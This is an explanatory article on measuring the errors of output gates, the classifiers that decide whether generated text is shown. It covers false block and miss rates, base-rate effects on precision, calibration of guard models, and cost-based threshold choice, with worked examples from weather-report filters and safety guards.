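# Precision and recall when a classifier decides which generated text is shown

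## What an output gate does and how its errors are counted

An output gate is a learned classifier that determines whether a text generator's output is shown to the reader or withheld. It scores each output and compares the score with a threshold. Developers use gates with chatbots, assistants that answer from retrieved documents, and software agents that send email or move money. The generators, now mostly large language models, produce some text that no one should see, such as broken sentences, false statements, and instructions for doing harm. An output is acceptable if it meets the system's own standard, and unacceptable otherwise. That standard may be grammar in one system and safety in another, but the gate's errors are counted the same way.

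### From the generator to the screen

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* shows the record of a blocked Gemini response. After the model wrote its answer, the filter estimated the probability of four kinds of harm: 0.11 for hate speech, 0.11 for harassment, 0.23 for sexually explicit content, and 0.95 for dangerous content. The system sorts these scores into four levels (negligible, low, medium, high), and 0.95 counts as high. The filter therefore marked the response as blocked, emptied the field that held its text, and gave "SAFETY" as the reason for stopping. The model gets no feedback from this process, so a gate of this kind changes what people see without changing the generator.

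In many gates, the classifier that produces a score like 0.95 is itself a language model. Meta's Llama Guard, a widely used family of such models, reads a text and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models for local linguistic contexts, computes the score from the probability of that word. If the model answers "unsafe" with probability 0.8, the score is 0.8, and if it answers "safe" with probability 0.8, the score is 0.2. Other gates use probes, small classifiers that compute a score from a language model's internal activations instead of its text.

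The threshold turns that number into a decision. In another of Google's examples, a developer tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter gives the answer a harassment probability of 0.72, which is medium. The developer has chosen the strictest setting, which blocks everything rated low or above, so the program gets nothing back. The setting that blocks only high ratings would have let the same answer through. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, Google leaves these adjustable filters off by default.

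Google's and Amazon's scores measure how bad a text is, so a lower threshold rejects more text. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* therefore advises customers who want a highly restricted service to set the threshold low. If a gate instead scores how *good* a text is, a higher threshold rejects more. Here, a strict gate means one that rejects more text, whichever kind of score it uses.

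When the gate rejects an output, the user gets a fallback instead. The fallback may be an error message, a refusal, a second attempt, or a template, which is a ready-made sentence with slots for data.

### Exact checks have nothing to trade

Some faults in generated text can be detected without a classifier. JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, has a fixed grammar. Under TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, the standard for the format, a text is valid only if it conforms strictly to that grammar, and a conforming program should reject any text that does not. A parser that enforces this rule has no score or threshold. Apart from bugs, it never rejects valid JSON or accepts invalid JSON, so there is no trade-off between the two errors to adjust.

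Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows the limit of such checks with an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three rules. The first caps the total that may go to any recipient in a day, which a program can enforce by adding up numbers. The second forbids sending anything after the user has revoked access, which a program can enforce by storing a single fact. The third forbids emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. A program can look up the recipient, but deciding whether the body of the email contains personal information requires a judgment about meaning, which only a fallible judge can make. That judge will have a rate of false alarms and a rate of misses, and its owner can lower one only by raising the other.

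Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that exact checks, though reliable and easy to run, will not catch most errors. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open models on turning restaurant orders into JSON. Each model processed 300 orders, once with the required structure described in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. With enforcement, every model produced structurally valid output every time, but the strongest model still got only 81% of the orders exactly right. The weakest got 2% right, and in 42% of cases it accepted an order that should not have gone to the kitchen, such as satay noodles for a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy.

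*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in data extraction. Across 21 models, nearly all output fitted the required structure, but the best model filled in only 83% of the values correctly from ordinary text, and the best score on meeting transcripts was 24%. A parser would have passed all of the wrong values. The share of harmful mistakes is smaller than these figures imply, because the scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American".

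Li's remedy is another layer of rules that compares each order with the menu and its list of allergens. This exact check helps, but it can catch an allergy only if the allergy has first been extracted correctly from the customer's sentence. In just under 5% of Li's cases, the models failed to carry the stated allergy over into the order. Learned gates are used when the decision depends on what a text means, and their errors are measured as rates.

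### Two ways to be wrong

A gate can reject an acceptable output or accept an unacceptable one. Suppose a generator produces 900 acceptable outputs and 100 unacceptable ones, and the gate accepts 630 of the acceptable outputs and 5 of the unacceptable ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| Unacceptable | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 635 | 365 | 1,000 |

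The *false block rate* is the share of acceptable outputs that the gate rejects, here 270 of 900, or 30%. The *miss rate* is the share of unacceptable outputs that it accepts, here 5 of 100, or 5%. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table.

Two further measures describe what the gate lets through. The *recall of acceptable outputs* is the share of acceptable outputs that the gate accepts, 630 of 900, or 70%, which equals one minus the false block rate. The *precision of accepted outputs* is the share of accepted outputs that are acceptable, 630 of 635, or 99.2%. Precision is calculated down a column of the table, so it combines counts from both rows.

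The gate reduces the share of bad outputs that a reader of this system sees from one in ten to one in 127. However, it replaces 365 of every 1,000 outputs with a fallback, and 270 of those 365 are good outputs that nobody sees.

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is a poor guide to these errors. The gate is correct in 725 of 1,000 cases, while a gate that accepted everything would be correct in 900. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) similarly warns that when most cases are harmless, a safety predictor can have high accuracy and still miss much of the real risk.

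Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. The pair of rates at a given threshold is the gate's *operating point*. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a study of probes that stay fixed while the model beneath them changes, distinguishes the operating point from statistical calibration, which is whether a score of 0.8 is right 80% of the time. A gate can have well-calibrated scores and still have a badly placed threshold.

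A classifier's error rates can change greatly with its threshold. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to recognise unsafe text, had it reason before each verdict, and averaged the results over nine test sets. At the default threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 15.3% of the safe texts and missed 23.1% of the unsafe ones. When they tightened the threshold so that it flagged no more than 1% of the safe texts, it missed 86.2% of the unsafe ones.

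Every choice of threshold trades misses against false blocks. Ray applies a classical statistical result by Neyman and Pearson to show that, for a gate with fixed information about an output, each miss rate has a minimum false block rate that no rule or combination of rules using the same information can beat. These minimum rates form a curve, and each threshold gives a point on or above it. To get below the curve, the developer has to give the gate more information. Choosing a point is a separate problem that depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

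### "High precision" means opposite things in two literatures

Precision and recall require choosing one class as the positive, the one the classifier is meant to find, and their formulas work with either choice. Researchers who build text generators mostly treat acceptable output as the positive. *Generate, Filter, and Rank* (Challa, Upasani et al., 2019) measures a grammar filter for weather reports by its recall of grammatical sentences when 98% of the sentences it accepts are grammatical. Safety researchers mostly treat unsafe text as the positive, because their classifiers are built to detect harm. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026), a benchmark for 18 guard models, defines precision as the share of flagged texts that are unsafe and recall as the share of unsafe texts that the model flags.

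The precision and recall of the gate in the table above depend on which class is treated as positive. With "acceptable" as the positive class, its precision is 99.2% and its recall is 70%. With "unsafe" as the positive class, its precision is 26%, because only 95 of its 365 rejections were correct, and its recall is 95%.

| Quantity | In the example | Name if "acceptable" is positive | Name if "unsafe" is positive |
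|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of accepted outputs | 630/635 = 99.2% | precision | negative predictive value |
| Recall of acceptable outputs | 630/900 = 70% | recall | true negative rate |
| False block rate | 270/900 = 30% | false negative rate | false positive rate |
| Miss rate | 5/100 = 5% | false positive rate | false negative rate |
| Share of rejections that are right | 95/365 = 26% | negative predictive value | precision |
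| Share of unacceptable outputs caught | 95/100 = 95% | true negative rate | recall |

"High precision at modest recall" describes opposite kinds of gate in the two fields. In a paper on text generation, it means a strict gate, which shows almost only good text but throws away a fair amount of good text to achieve that. In a safety paper, it means a lenient gate, which is nearly always right when it blocks something but lets a fair amount of harm through. Chegini and colleagues call safety detection "precision-sensitive" because false alarms are a serious problem. They argue that a classifier that wrongly flags 10% of harmless queries degrades the service for millions of people, and they want false positive rates below 1%. The example gate, at 30%, is useless by that standard but rather good by Challa and colleagues' standard.

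Both usages are valid, but carrying a recommendation from one literature into the other without translating its terms causes problems. The names in the left-hand column are safe to use because they describe what is being counted.

### How the base rate moves precision

The *base rate* is the share of the generator's outputs that are acceptable before the gate acts. It belongs to the generator and its traffic, and yet it has a large effect on the gate's precision. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for the recall of acceptable outputs and *m* for the miss rate. Of *N* outputs, *bN* are acceptable and the gate accepts *r* of those, which makes *brN*. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are unacceptable and the gate accepts *m* of those, which makes (1 − *b*)*mN*. Precision is the acceptable part divided by the whole, and *N* cancels:

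precision of accepted outputs = *b*·*r* / (*b*·*r* + (1 − *b*)·*m*)

For the example, this gives a precision of 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.005), or 99.2%, as before. If the generator deteriorates until only half its outputs are acceptable, and the gate stays the same, precision falls to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.025), or 93.3%. One accepted output in 15 is then bad, even though the gate's recall and miss rate have not changed.

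The relation is easier to see in odds. The odds that an accepted output is acceptable equal *b*/(1 − *b*), which comes from the generator, times *r*/*m*, which comes from the gate. In the example, that is 9 times 14, or 126 to 1.

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the same relation for classifiers in general and explains why only precision depends on the mix. Each of the two error rates is a ratio within one class, so adding more members of the other class does not change it. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) develops a practical use of this result. A developer can measure the two rates on a test set with any convenient mix, then calculate what precision would be at the base rate of real traffic, or plot it across a range of base rates.

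The mirror image of the formula gives the share of rejections that are right. Write *u* for the share of outputs that are unsafe, *c* for the share of those that the gate catches, and *f* for the false block rate:

share of rejections that are right = *u*·*c* / (*u*·*c* + (1 − *u*)·*f*)

If one output in 10,000 is unsafe, a million outputs contain 100 unsafe ones and 999,900 acceptable ones. A gate that catches 90% of the unsafe outputs and blocks only 0.1% of the acceptable ones stops 90 unsafe outputs and about 1,000 acceptable ones. About 8% of its roughly 1,090 rejections are correct.

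The gate is useful even though only 8% of its rejections are correct, because it removes nine tenths of the harmful outputs and blocks only one acceptable output in a thousand. But a person who reviews the rejections will find that eleven out of twelve are false alarms, and a company that suspended users after a single rejection would mostly suspend innocent people. The precision of accepted outputs is also a poor measure of the gate at this base rate, because it rises only from 99.99% without the gate to 99.999% with it.

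The classifier would have to be far more selective for even half of its rejections to be right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which deals with tools that predict violent re-arrest, states the requirement as a ratio, *c*/*f*, the rate at which a tool flags true cases divided by the rate at which it flags false ones. At a base rate of 1%, the ratio must be at least 99. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, it must be at least 9,999. The gate above has a ratio of 900. To reach 9,999 while still catching 90% of the harm, it could block only about one acceptable output in 11,000.

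Harms this rare do occur in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare. A news report, heise online's *ChatGPT*, gives the company's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages (one in 10,000) show signs of problems such as psychosis or mania. These figures cover all situations in which a bad answer could do damage, so bad answers to those messages must be rarer.

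Benchmarks have a very different share of unsafe responses. In Wu and colleagues' collection, 45% of the final responses are unsafe, partly because they generated half their material with models whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The most balanced guard model they tested on those responses, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, had a false block rate of 14.8% and a miss rate of 10.6%. Putting these two rates into the formulas gives the following.

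| Unsafe share of outputs | Precision of accepted outputs | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (the benchmark) | 90.8% | 83% |
| 10% | 98.6% | 40% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.999% | 0.06% |

If five out of six of a guard model's rejections are correct on the benchmark, about one in 1,650 would be correct at the rare-harm rate.

The calculation assumes that the two error rates stay constant as the base rate changes, but in practice they may not. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests this on software that detects agents under an attacker's control. When 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, one detector, with its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, had a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. That precision follows from the formula, but it also depended on which harmless runs were in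 the pool. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only hard negatives, which are harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. A false block rate therefore holds for a particular mix of acceptable outputs, and a gate that rarely blocks everyday conversation may block much more from nurses, novelists or security researchers, whose acceptable texts look more like the unacceptable ones.

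## The argument for showing fewer outputs but almost no bad ones

In 2019, commercial assistants mostly built their answers from templates. Arun, Batra and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, explain in *Best Practices for Data-Efficient Modeling in NLG* (2020; NLG is natural language generation) that templates are fast and correct by design. But people have to write new ones for each variation of an answer and usually for each new subject, and the results sound stiff, so Facebook wanted an alternative. Neural networks learn their phrasing from examples and sound more natural, but they occasionally produce a sentence that no company would want to show. Challa and colleagues, also at Facebook, proposed applying a strict filter to the networks' output and using a template when nothing passed.

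### Generate, filter and rank

Systems with several generators usually followed a method called generate and rank, in which the generators propose candidate sentences, a statistical model scores them, and the user sees the one with the best score. Challa and colleagues saw three problems with this. The ranker tends to give low scores to good sentences that contain rare words, such as the names of small towns. It does not compare the sentence with the data, so it may give the best score to a fluent sentence that leaves something out. And it always picks a candidate, even when all of them are bad. Challa and colleagues thought the method confused whether a sentence is acceptable, which has a right answer, with how natural it sounds, which is a matter of taste. They added a filter that removes unacceptable candidates before the ranker chooses among the rest.

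Challa, Upasani and colleagues (2019) tried this on weather reports. Each input to a generator, called a scenario, is a goal plus some data, such as reporting the current conditions in London given a temperature of 32 degrees Fahrenheit and heavy blowing snow. They collected human-written reports for such scenarios and used them to build four generators. Three were recurrent neural networks, and the fourth retrieved an old report and filled in new values. (The paper's abstract counts three generators, but its tables list four.) Each generator wrote three responses to every scenario in a held-out set. After near-duplicates were removed, about 33,000 responses remained for people to judge. The team released these in *Dataset for Generate, Filter, and Rank* with two yes-or-no labels each, one for grammar and one for whether the text correctly expresses the scenario.

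About 86% of the responses were correct, but only 56% were grammatical. The ungrammatical ones contained errors such as "an 61 percent chance" of snow and "1 degrees", or kept repeating "with". Because grammar was the bigger problem, the team built its filter to check only grammar. The filter was a small convolutional neural network, a classifier that looks for informative sequences of two to five words. The team replaced place names, dates and numbers with placeholders, assuming these do not affect sentence structure, and included which generator had written each sentence as an input to the network.

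The team fixed precision at 98%, so that only 2% of the sentences let through would be bad, and compared classifiers by recall, the share of good sentences they kept. The network's recall was 72.8%, or 71.9% when it wasn't given the name of the generator. A classifier built from decision trees reached 63.8%.

Ranking alone put an ungrammatical response first in 29.4% of scenarios. Adding the filter before the same ranker cut this to 2.4%. It also cut the share of top-ranked responses with the wrong content from 8.2% to 0.75%, although the filter was not trained to judge content. Challa and colleagues warn that a grammar filter is still not enough to solve both the grammar and content problems.

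In about 12% of scenarios, none of the candidates was grammatical, so even a perfect ranker would have shown a bad sentence. In the remaining 17 or so points of the 29.4%, the ranker chose a bad sentence over a good one. The ranker was deliberately simple, and a better one would reduce the 17 points, but a system has to be able to reject every candidate to reduce the 12. The comparison seems to have covered every scenario in the dataset, including those the filter had learned from, so the 2.4% may slightly overstate how well the filter works.

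### What the gate accepts and what it throws away

The filter's miss rate, the share of ungrammatical responses it accepts, is about 2%. Challa and colleagues do not report this rate, but it can be calculated from their figures. Their test set has 3,829 grammatical responses and 2,796 ungrammatical ones. At a recall of 72.8%, the filter accepts about 2,787 of the grammatical responses. If these make up 98% of everything it accepts, it accepts about 2,844 responses in total, of which about 57 are ungrammatical.

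The false block rate is 27.2%, or about 1,040 grammatical responses. Altogether the gate rejects 57% of the test responses. A user would see the fallback less often than that, because the system needs only one acceptable candidate per scenario. Challa and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies more heavily on a fallback, and call this an acceptable trade-off where standards are high, but they do not report how often the fallback was needed. The fallback is the right outcome in the 12% of scenarios without a grammatical candidate, so 12% is a rough minimum.

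At Facebook, Heidari, Einolghozati and colleagues later compared two pairings of generator and filter for weather reports, both built from a few hundred annotated examples (*Getting to Production with Few-shot Natural Language Generation Models*, 2021). An exact check on the structure of a small network's output rejected 14.4% of responses, while a learned gate behind a larger, pretrained generator rejected 3.6%. These systems wrote one response per request, so every rejection would have sent the user a fallback. The team considered the first pairing less suitable partly because it rejected more responses.

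### Three premises

The case for a strict gate is an argument about consequences, and it needs three premises:

1. A bad output that the user sees costs much more than a good output that the system withholds.
2. Something acceptable can take the place of whatever the gate rejects.
3. The precision measured on test data holds in use.

If all three are true, developers should set the threshold so that almost everything the user sees is acceptable, even if recall is modest. Dušek, Sevegnani and colleagues (2019) had the same idea that year. In *Automatic Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation*, they trained a network to rate generated sentences and suggested that a system could switch to a backup, such as templates, whenever the rating fell below a threshold. Their ratings were too rough for a strict threshold. The best version that needed no human-written reference for the sentence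 being rated had a correlation of only 0.37 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The first premise matters because a strict gate usually makes more mistakes than a lenient one. In *Building Adaptive Acceptability Classifiers for Neural NLG*, Batra, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested gates on 1,470 replies from an assistant that sets alarms, of which 102 were unacceptable. The strictest gate accepted 71.8% of the acceptable replies and 6.2% of the unacceptable ones. It would therefore withhold about 386 good replies to stop about 96 bad ones. If both kinds of mistake did equal harm, the assistant would do better with no gate, making 102 mistakes instead of about 392. The gate is better than showing everything only if a bad reply does more than four times as much harm as a withheld good one.

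When a team chooses a measure to compare gates, it also chooses how to weigh showing bad outputs against withholding good ones. Batra and colleagues used macro-F1, which gives the two classes equal weight. By that measure, a different gate was best for alarms, although it accepted 66.1% of the bad replies along with 96.3% of the good ones. Its precision was 95.1%, compared with 99.4% for the strict gate. Anyone who believes the first premise would choose the strict gate, despite its lower macro-F1.

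For weather reports, the premise is plausible but untested. Challa and colleagues argue that such errors risk making a system seem unreliable or unintelligent, but they don't quantify the damage. Software offers better evidence because a bad output there can spoil later ones, whereas a bad sentence about snow doesn't affect the next forecast. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code the agent had left behind. After an undetected mistake, the next request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request did on the human developers' code.

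The second premise mostly holds for weather reports. Challa and colleagues suggest falling back on the sentence "Here's your weather forecast" above a card with the data, which is dull but answers the question. Arun and colleagues report that Facebook's production systems used templates whenever a response failed an exact check of its structure. According to Heidari and colleagues, the weather templates gave only simplified content, because the team thought the subject too complex to write satisfactory templates for every combination of facts. Users therefore lost some detail when a forecast was rejected, even if the fallback worked perfectly.

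A strict gate is much less valuable if the fallback can also be bad. In the weather test set, taken one response at a time, the gate misses about 9 bad sentences per 1,000 outputs and sends 571 to the fallback. A fallback that was wrong 5% of the time would add about 29 bad answers to those 9. Most of the bad text users saw would then come from the fallback, and making the gate stricter would send more users to it. If no acceptable fallback exists, as with a question that only the generator can answer, a rejection leaves the user with no answer.

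Without the third premise, a strict threshold may block good output without making bad output rare. The developer chooses the threshold because 98% of accepted responses were good in one sample. If precision in use turns out to be 90%, the system still withholds a quarter of its good output, and one in ten of the responses it shows is bad.

### Why modest recall can be cheap

At a recall of 72.8%, the classifier rejects more than a quarter of good sentences, but a user needs only one per scenario. If a scenario has three good candidates and the classifier accepts each independently with probability 0.728, the chance that it rejects all three is 0.272 × 0.272 × 0.272, or about 2%.

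| Good candidates for the scenario | Chance that the gate rejects all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27.2% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.5% |

If a system can generate several candidates, it can also use a classifier that rejects many of them. The classifier may reject the sentence the ranker scored highest, but the user still gets a good one.

The 2% figure assumes that the gate accepts or rejects each candidate independently, which may not hold. All the candidates for one scenario describe the same weather in the same place, so whatever makes the gate reject one, such as an unusual condition it has rarely encountered, may well make it reject the others. If the gate always treated the three candidates alike, the chance of losing them all would be 27.2%, the same as with one candidate. The published results do not show where the true figure lies between 2% and 27.2%.

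The same objection applies to the generators, and the 12% of scenarios in which every candidate was ungrammatical are evidence for it. In the test set, the share of ungrammatical responses ranged from 31% to 64% across the four generators. If their failures were independent and each generator gave one response, all four responses would be ungrammatical in under 4% of scenarios. With up to three responses from each, the figure should be even lower. The observed 12% suggests that some scenarios were hard for all four generators.

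Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the results. An experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that independently written versions often fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment and repeats the test with twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%.

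Cuadron and Gupta found the same pattern in longer tasks. All ten agents failed on the first attempt at 16% of the 280 chains of coding requests. If the agents' failures had been independent, the expected number of such chains would have been less than one.

Unsafe responses also cluster on certain prompts. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark 150 times each on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. An automatic judge rated 7.54% of the responses unsafe. If every response had carried that risk regardless of the prompt, practically every prompt would have produced at least one unsafe response in 150 tries. Only 1,554 did, and on average more than one in four responses to those prompts was unsafe. The judge agreed with a human rater on only 80% of a sample, so the exact counts are uncertain.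 But random errors would have spread the failures over more prompts, so they cannot explain the clustering.

Extra candidates therefore help least on the inputs where the generator is weakest. The results of Nogueira and colleagues indicate that mixing different generators helps more than sampling one repeatedly, but mixing recovers only part of the theoretical benefit. The four weather generators were of different types, but all had learned from the same collection of human-written reports.

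Extra candidates also give bad sentences more chances to pass the gate. Each ungrammatical candidate has a 2% chance of passing. If a scenario has twelve of them and no good ones, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%, again assuming independence, and the ranker can then choose only a bad sentence. The precision of accepted outputs is therefore not quite the same as the share of good sentences that users see, because precision counts every candidate the gate accepts, while users see only the top-ranked one for each scenario. The difference was small for the weather filter, where 2% of accepted candidates and 2.4% of top-ranked ones were ungrammatical.

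Systems that write a single answer, like those of Heidari and colleagues, get neither the benefit nor the added risk. Whenever the classifier wrongly blocks a good answer, the user sees a fallback instead.

### When the number of bad outputs changes

The third premise can fail because the generator makes more mistakes than it did in the test, or because it makes different ones. The first case is simpler because the formula for precision already includes the number of mistakes. The figures below are per 1,000 outputs and vary only the share of good outputs that the weather gate receives, with its recall fixed at 72.8% and its miss rate at 2%.

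| Share of outputs that are good before the gate | Precision of accepted outputs | Good outputs withheld | Bad outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93.9% | 82 | 686 |
| 58% (the test set) | 98.0% | 157 | 413 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 258 | 49 |

One accepted sentence in 16 is bad in the top row of the table, compared with about one in 680 in the bottom row. Both extremes are plausible, since two of the four weather generators produced grammatical responses only about 37% of the time on the test set, while 93% of the alarm replies that Batra and colleagues tested were acceptable.

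The strict alarm gate had higher published precision than the weather gate, 99.4% against 98%, even though it was the worse filter. It let through 6.2% of bad replies, three times the weather gate's rate, with almost the same recall. Its precision was higher because its generator made so few mistakes to begin with. With the weather test set's mix of good and bad replies, its precision would have been about 94%.

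A precision figure from one setting can be much further off than this in another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports that one detector averaged 95.5% precision across two data pools made up mostly of true cases, but only 18.3% in a third pool where true cases were rare.

In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, the tools' ranking by precision stays the same whatever the share of bad citations, as long as their error rates don't change. A developer can therefore use one test to choose between two classifiers, even if neither will have the same precision in use.

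If the gate's two error rates stay fixed, its precision rises as the generator improves, but its benefit declines. In the table, when 30% of outputs are good, the gate stops more than eight bad outputs for every good one it withholds. When 95% are good, it withholds more than five good outputs for every bad one it stops. The argument then needs a stronger version of its first premise, because the gate is better than no gate only if showing a bad output does more than five times as much harm as withholding a good one.

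Heidari and colleagues had a generator near that end of the range. On a realistic set of weather requests, human judges found 97.8% of a similar model's responses acceptable before filtering. The learned gate raised this to 98.8%, a gain of 1 point out of a possible 2.2.

All these calculations hold the gate's two error rates fixed. But a new generator may make new kinds of mistakes, and a gate that wasn't trained on them may accept far more than 2% of the sentences that contain them.

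## Choosing the threshold

How strict the threshold should be depends on how much more harm comes from showing a bad output than from withholding a good one. A developer who can quantify these harms can calculate the threshold from them. Developers who can't can cap one error rate, or give each kind of error a weight and minimise the weighted sum.

### Calculating the threshold from costs

Let *G* be the value of showing a good output, *B* the value of showing a bad one, and *F* the value of the fallback. If an output is good with probability *p*, showing it is worth *pG* + (1 − *p*)*B* on average, and withholding it is worth *F*. Showing it is the better choice when *pG* + (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *F*. Solving for *p* gives the rule:

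accept the output if *p* > (*F* − *B*) / (*G* − *B*)

Suppose a good output is worth 1 and a bad one −10, so one bad output cancels the benefit of ten good ones. The threshold then depends on the fallback.

| Fallback | Value *F* | Accept if the probability of a good output exceeds | Highest acceptable risk of a bad output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A template that answers almost as well | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9% |
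| A template that leaves out some detail | 0.6 | 0.96 | 3.6% |
| An error message that annoys the user | −1 | 0.82 | 18.2% |

A better fallback justifies a stricter gate, because the user loses less when the gate rejects an output. If the fallback is the error message, the gate should show an output that has a 15% chance of being bad. If the fallback is as good as a good output, the threshold reaches 1 and the system may as well always use the fallback. If the fallback is worse than a bad output, the threshold falls below 0 and the gate should accept everything.

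The risk in the last column equals (*G* − *F*)/(*G* − *B*). Raising the fallback's value, *F*, from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts this risk to a quarter. *B* would have to fall from −10 to −43 to have the same effect. It is therefore as important to estimate the fallback's value carefully as it is to estimate the damage a bad output does.

*F* is the value of whatever the user gets next, which may be another candidate from the generator. While other good candidates remain, *F* is close to *G* and the best threshold is very strict. When only one candidate is left, *F* drops to the value of the template, so the best threshold is lower.

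The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best way for a pattern recognition system to trade errors against rejections. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023), Franc, Prusa and Voracek restate it: a classifier should abstain whenever the expected loss from its answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. Chow counted every error as equally bad, and later authors extended the rule to errors of different severity. In a gate, the "answer" is the generated text. Compared with showing a good output, showing a bad one loses *G* − *B* and using the fallback loses *G* − *F*. The gate should therefore reject when (1 − *p*)(*G* − *B*) exceeds *G* − *F*, which is the same rule rearranged.

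### When the score is not a probability

The cost rule uses the probability *p* that an output is good, but a classifier provides only a score. The score equals *p* if it is calibrated. Suppose only 85% of the outputs with a score of 0.96 are good. An output at that score is then worth 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, although the developer expected it to be worth about as much as the fallback, 0.6.

The usual measure of this problem is the expected calibration error. It groups a classifier's decisions by confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct decisions, and averages the gaps. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured it for nine open guard models on 12 datasets. On model responses, the best guard had an average error of 11.4%, and Llama Guard 3 had 24.0%. An error above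 10% usually counts as poor. On one of the datasets, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their decisions with 90% to 100% confidence. The stricter thresholds in the table fall in that range, so overconfident scores affect them most.

The error also depended on which model had written the text. For Llama Guard 2, it was 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr. A developer who replaces the generator may therefore have to recalibrate the classifier.

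Some newer guards are better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how likely a text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then compares the two. Its average calibration error was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a calibration error of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, a guard for assistants that handle images as well as text. Temperature scaling reduced that to 1.5%. This method divides the classifier's raw score by a single number, fitted on labelled examples, before converting it to a probability. It makes all the probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order.

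Rescaling cannot help if the classifier gives the same score to very different texts. Na also tested a guard that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When its false positive rate was capped at 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Chegini and colleagues found a similar collapse. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of the problem in commercial language models asked to score emails for phishing, whose scores took only 10 or 11 different values. If no score lies between 0.90 and 0.99, for example, thresholds of 0.96 and 0.98 produce the same gate.

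An incorrect base rate can also cause errors. The formula that LLaDA-Guard uses to turn its score into a probability treats safe and unsafe texts as equally common. If only 1% of texts are unsafe, the true odds that a text is safe are 99 times what the converted score implies. With the values above and a fallback worth 0.6, the gate should then reject a text only if its converted score gives at least a 79% probability that it is unsafe. Training data can build a similar assumption into other classifiers. Batra and colleagues trained theirs on equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable replies, although 93% of the alarm replies in their test were acceptable.

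A developer with labelled outputs from the real system can choose the threshold without using probabilities. For each possible threshold, the developer adds up the values of the good outputs, bad outputs and fallbacks that users would have seen, and keeps the threshold with the highest total. Franc and colleagues show that this method only needs scores that rank outputs correctly by risk.

Classifiers also tend to be better at ranking texts than at giving them accurate scores. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, Qwen3Guard's largest version ranked unsafe texts above safe ones better than LLaDA-Guard did. The area under its precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, was 89.8 against 84.5. Yet at the standard threshold of 0.5, Qwen3Guard had the lower F1 score, 68.9 against 77.6, so its threshold was badly placed for that data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains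 models to estimate whether a guard's decision is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, the best calibration error was about 21%, but the estimates still ranked correct decisions above wrong ones well.

A single threshold may not be enough if the estimated probabilities are wrong in different ways for different groups of outputs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Its example is classifying satellite and aerial images, but a text gate could also have a separate threshold for each generator or kind of harm.

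### Fixing one error rate

Many developers can't say how much harm a bad output does, but they know what rate of one kind of error they can accept. They can hold errors of that kind at that rate and choose the gate that makes the other error rate as low as possible. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification, after the result that Ray applied to gates.

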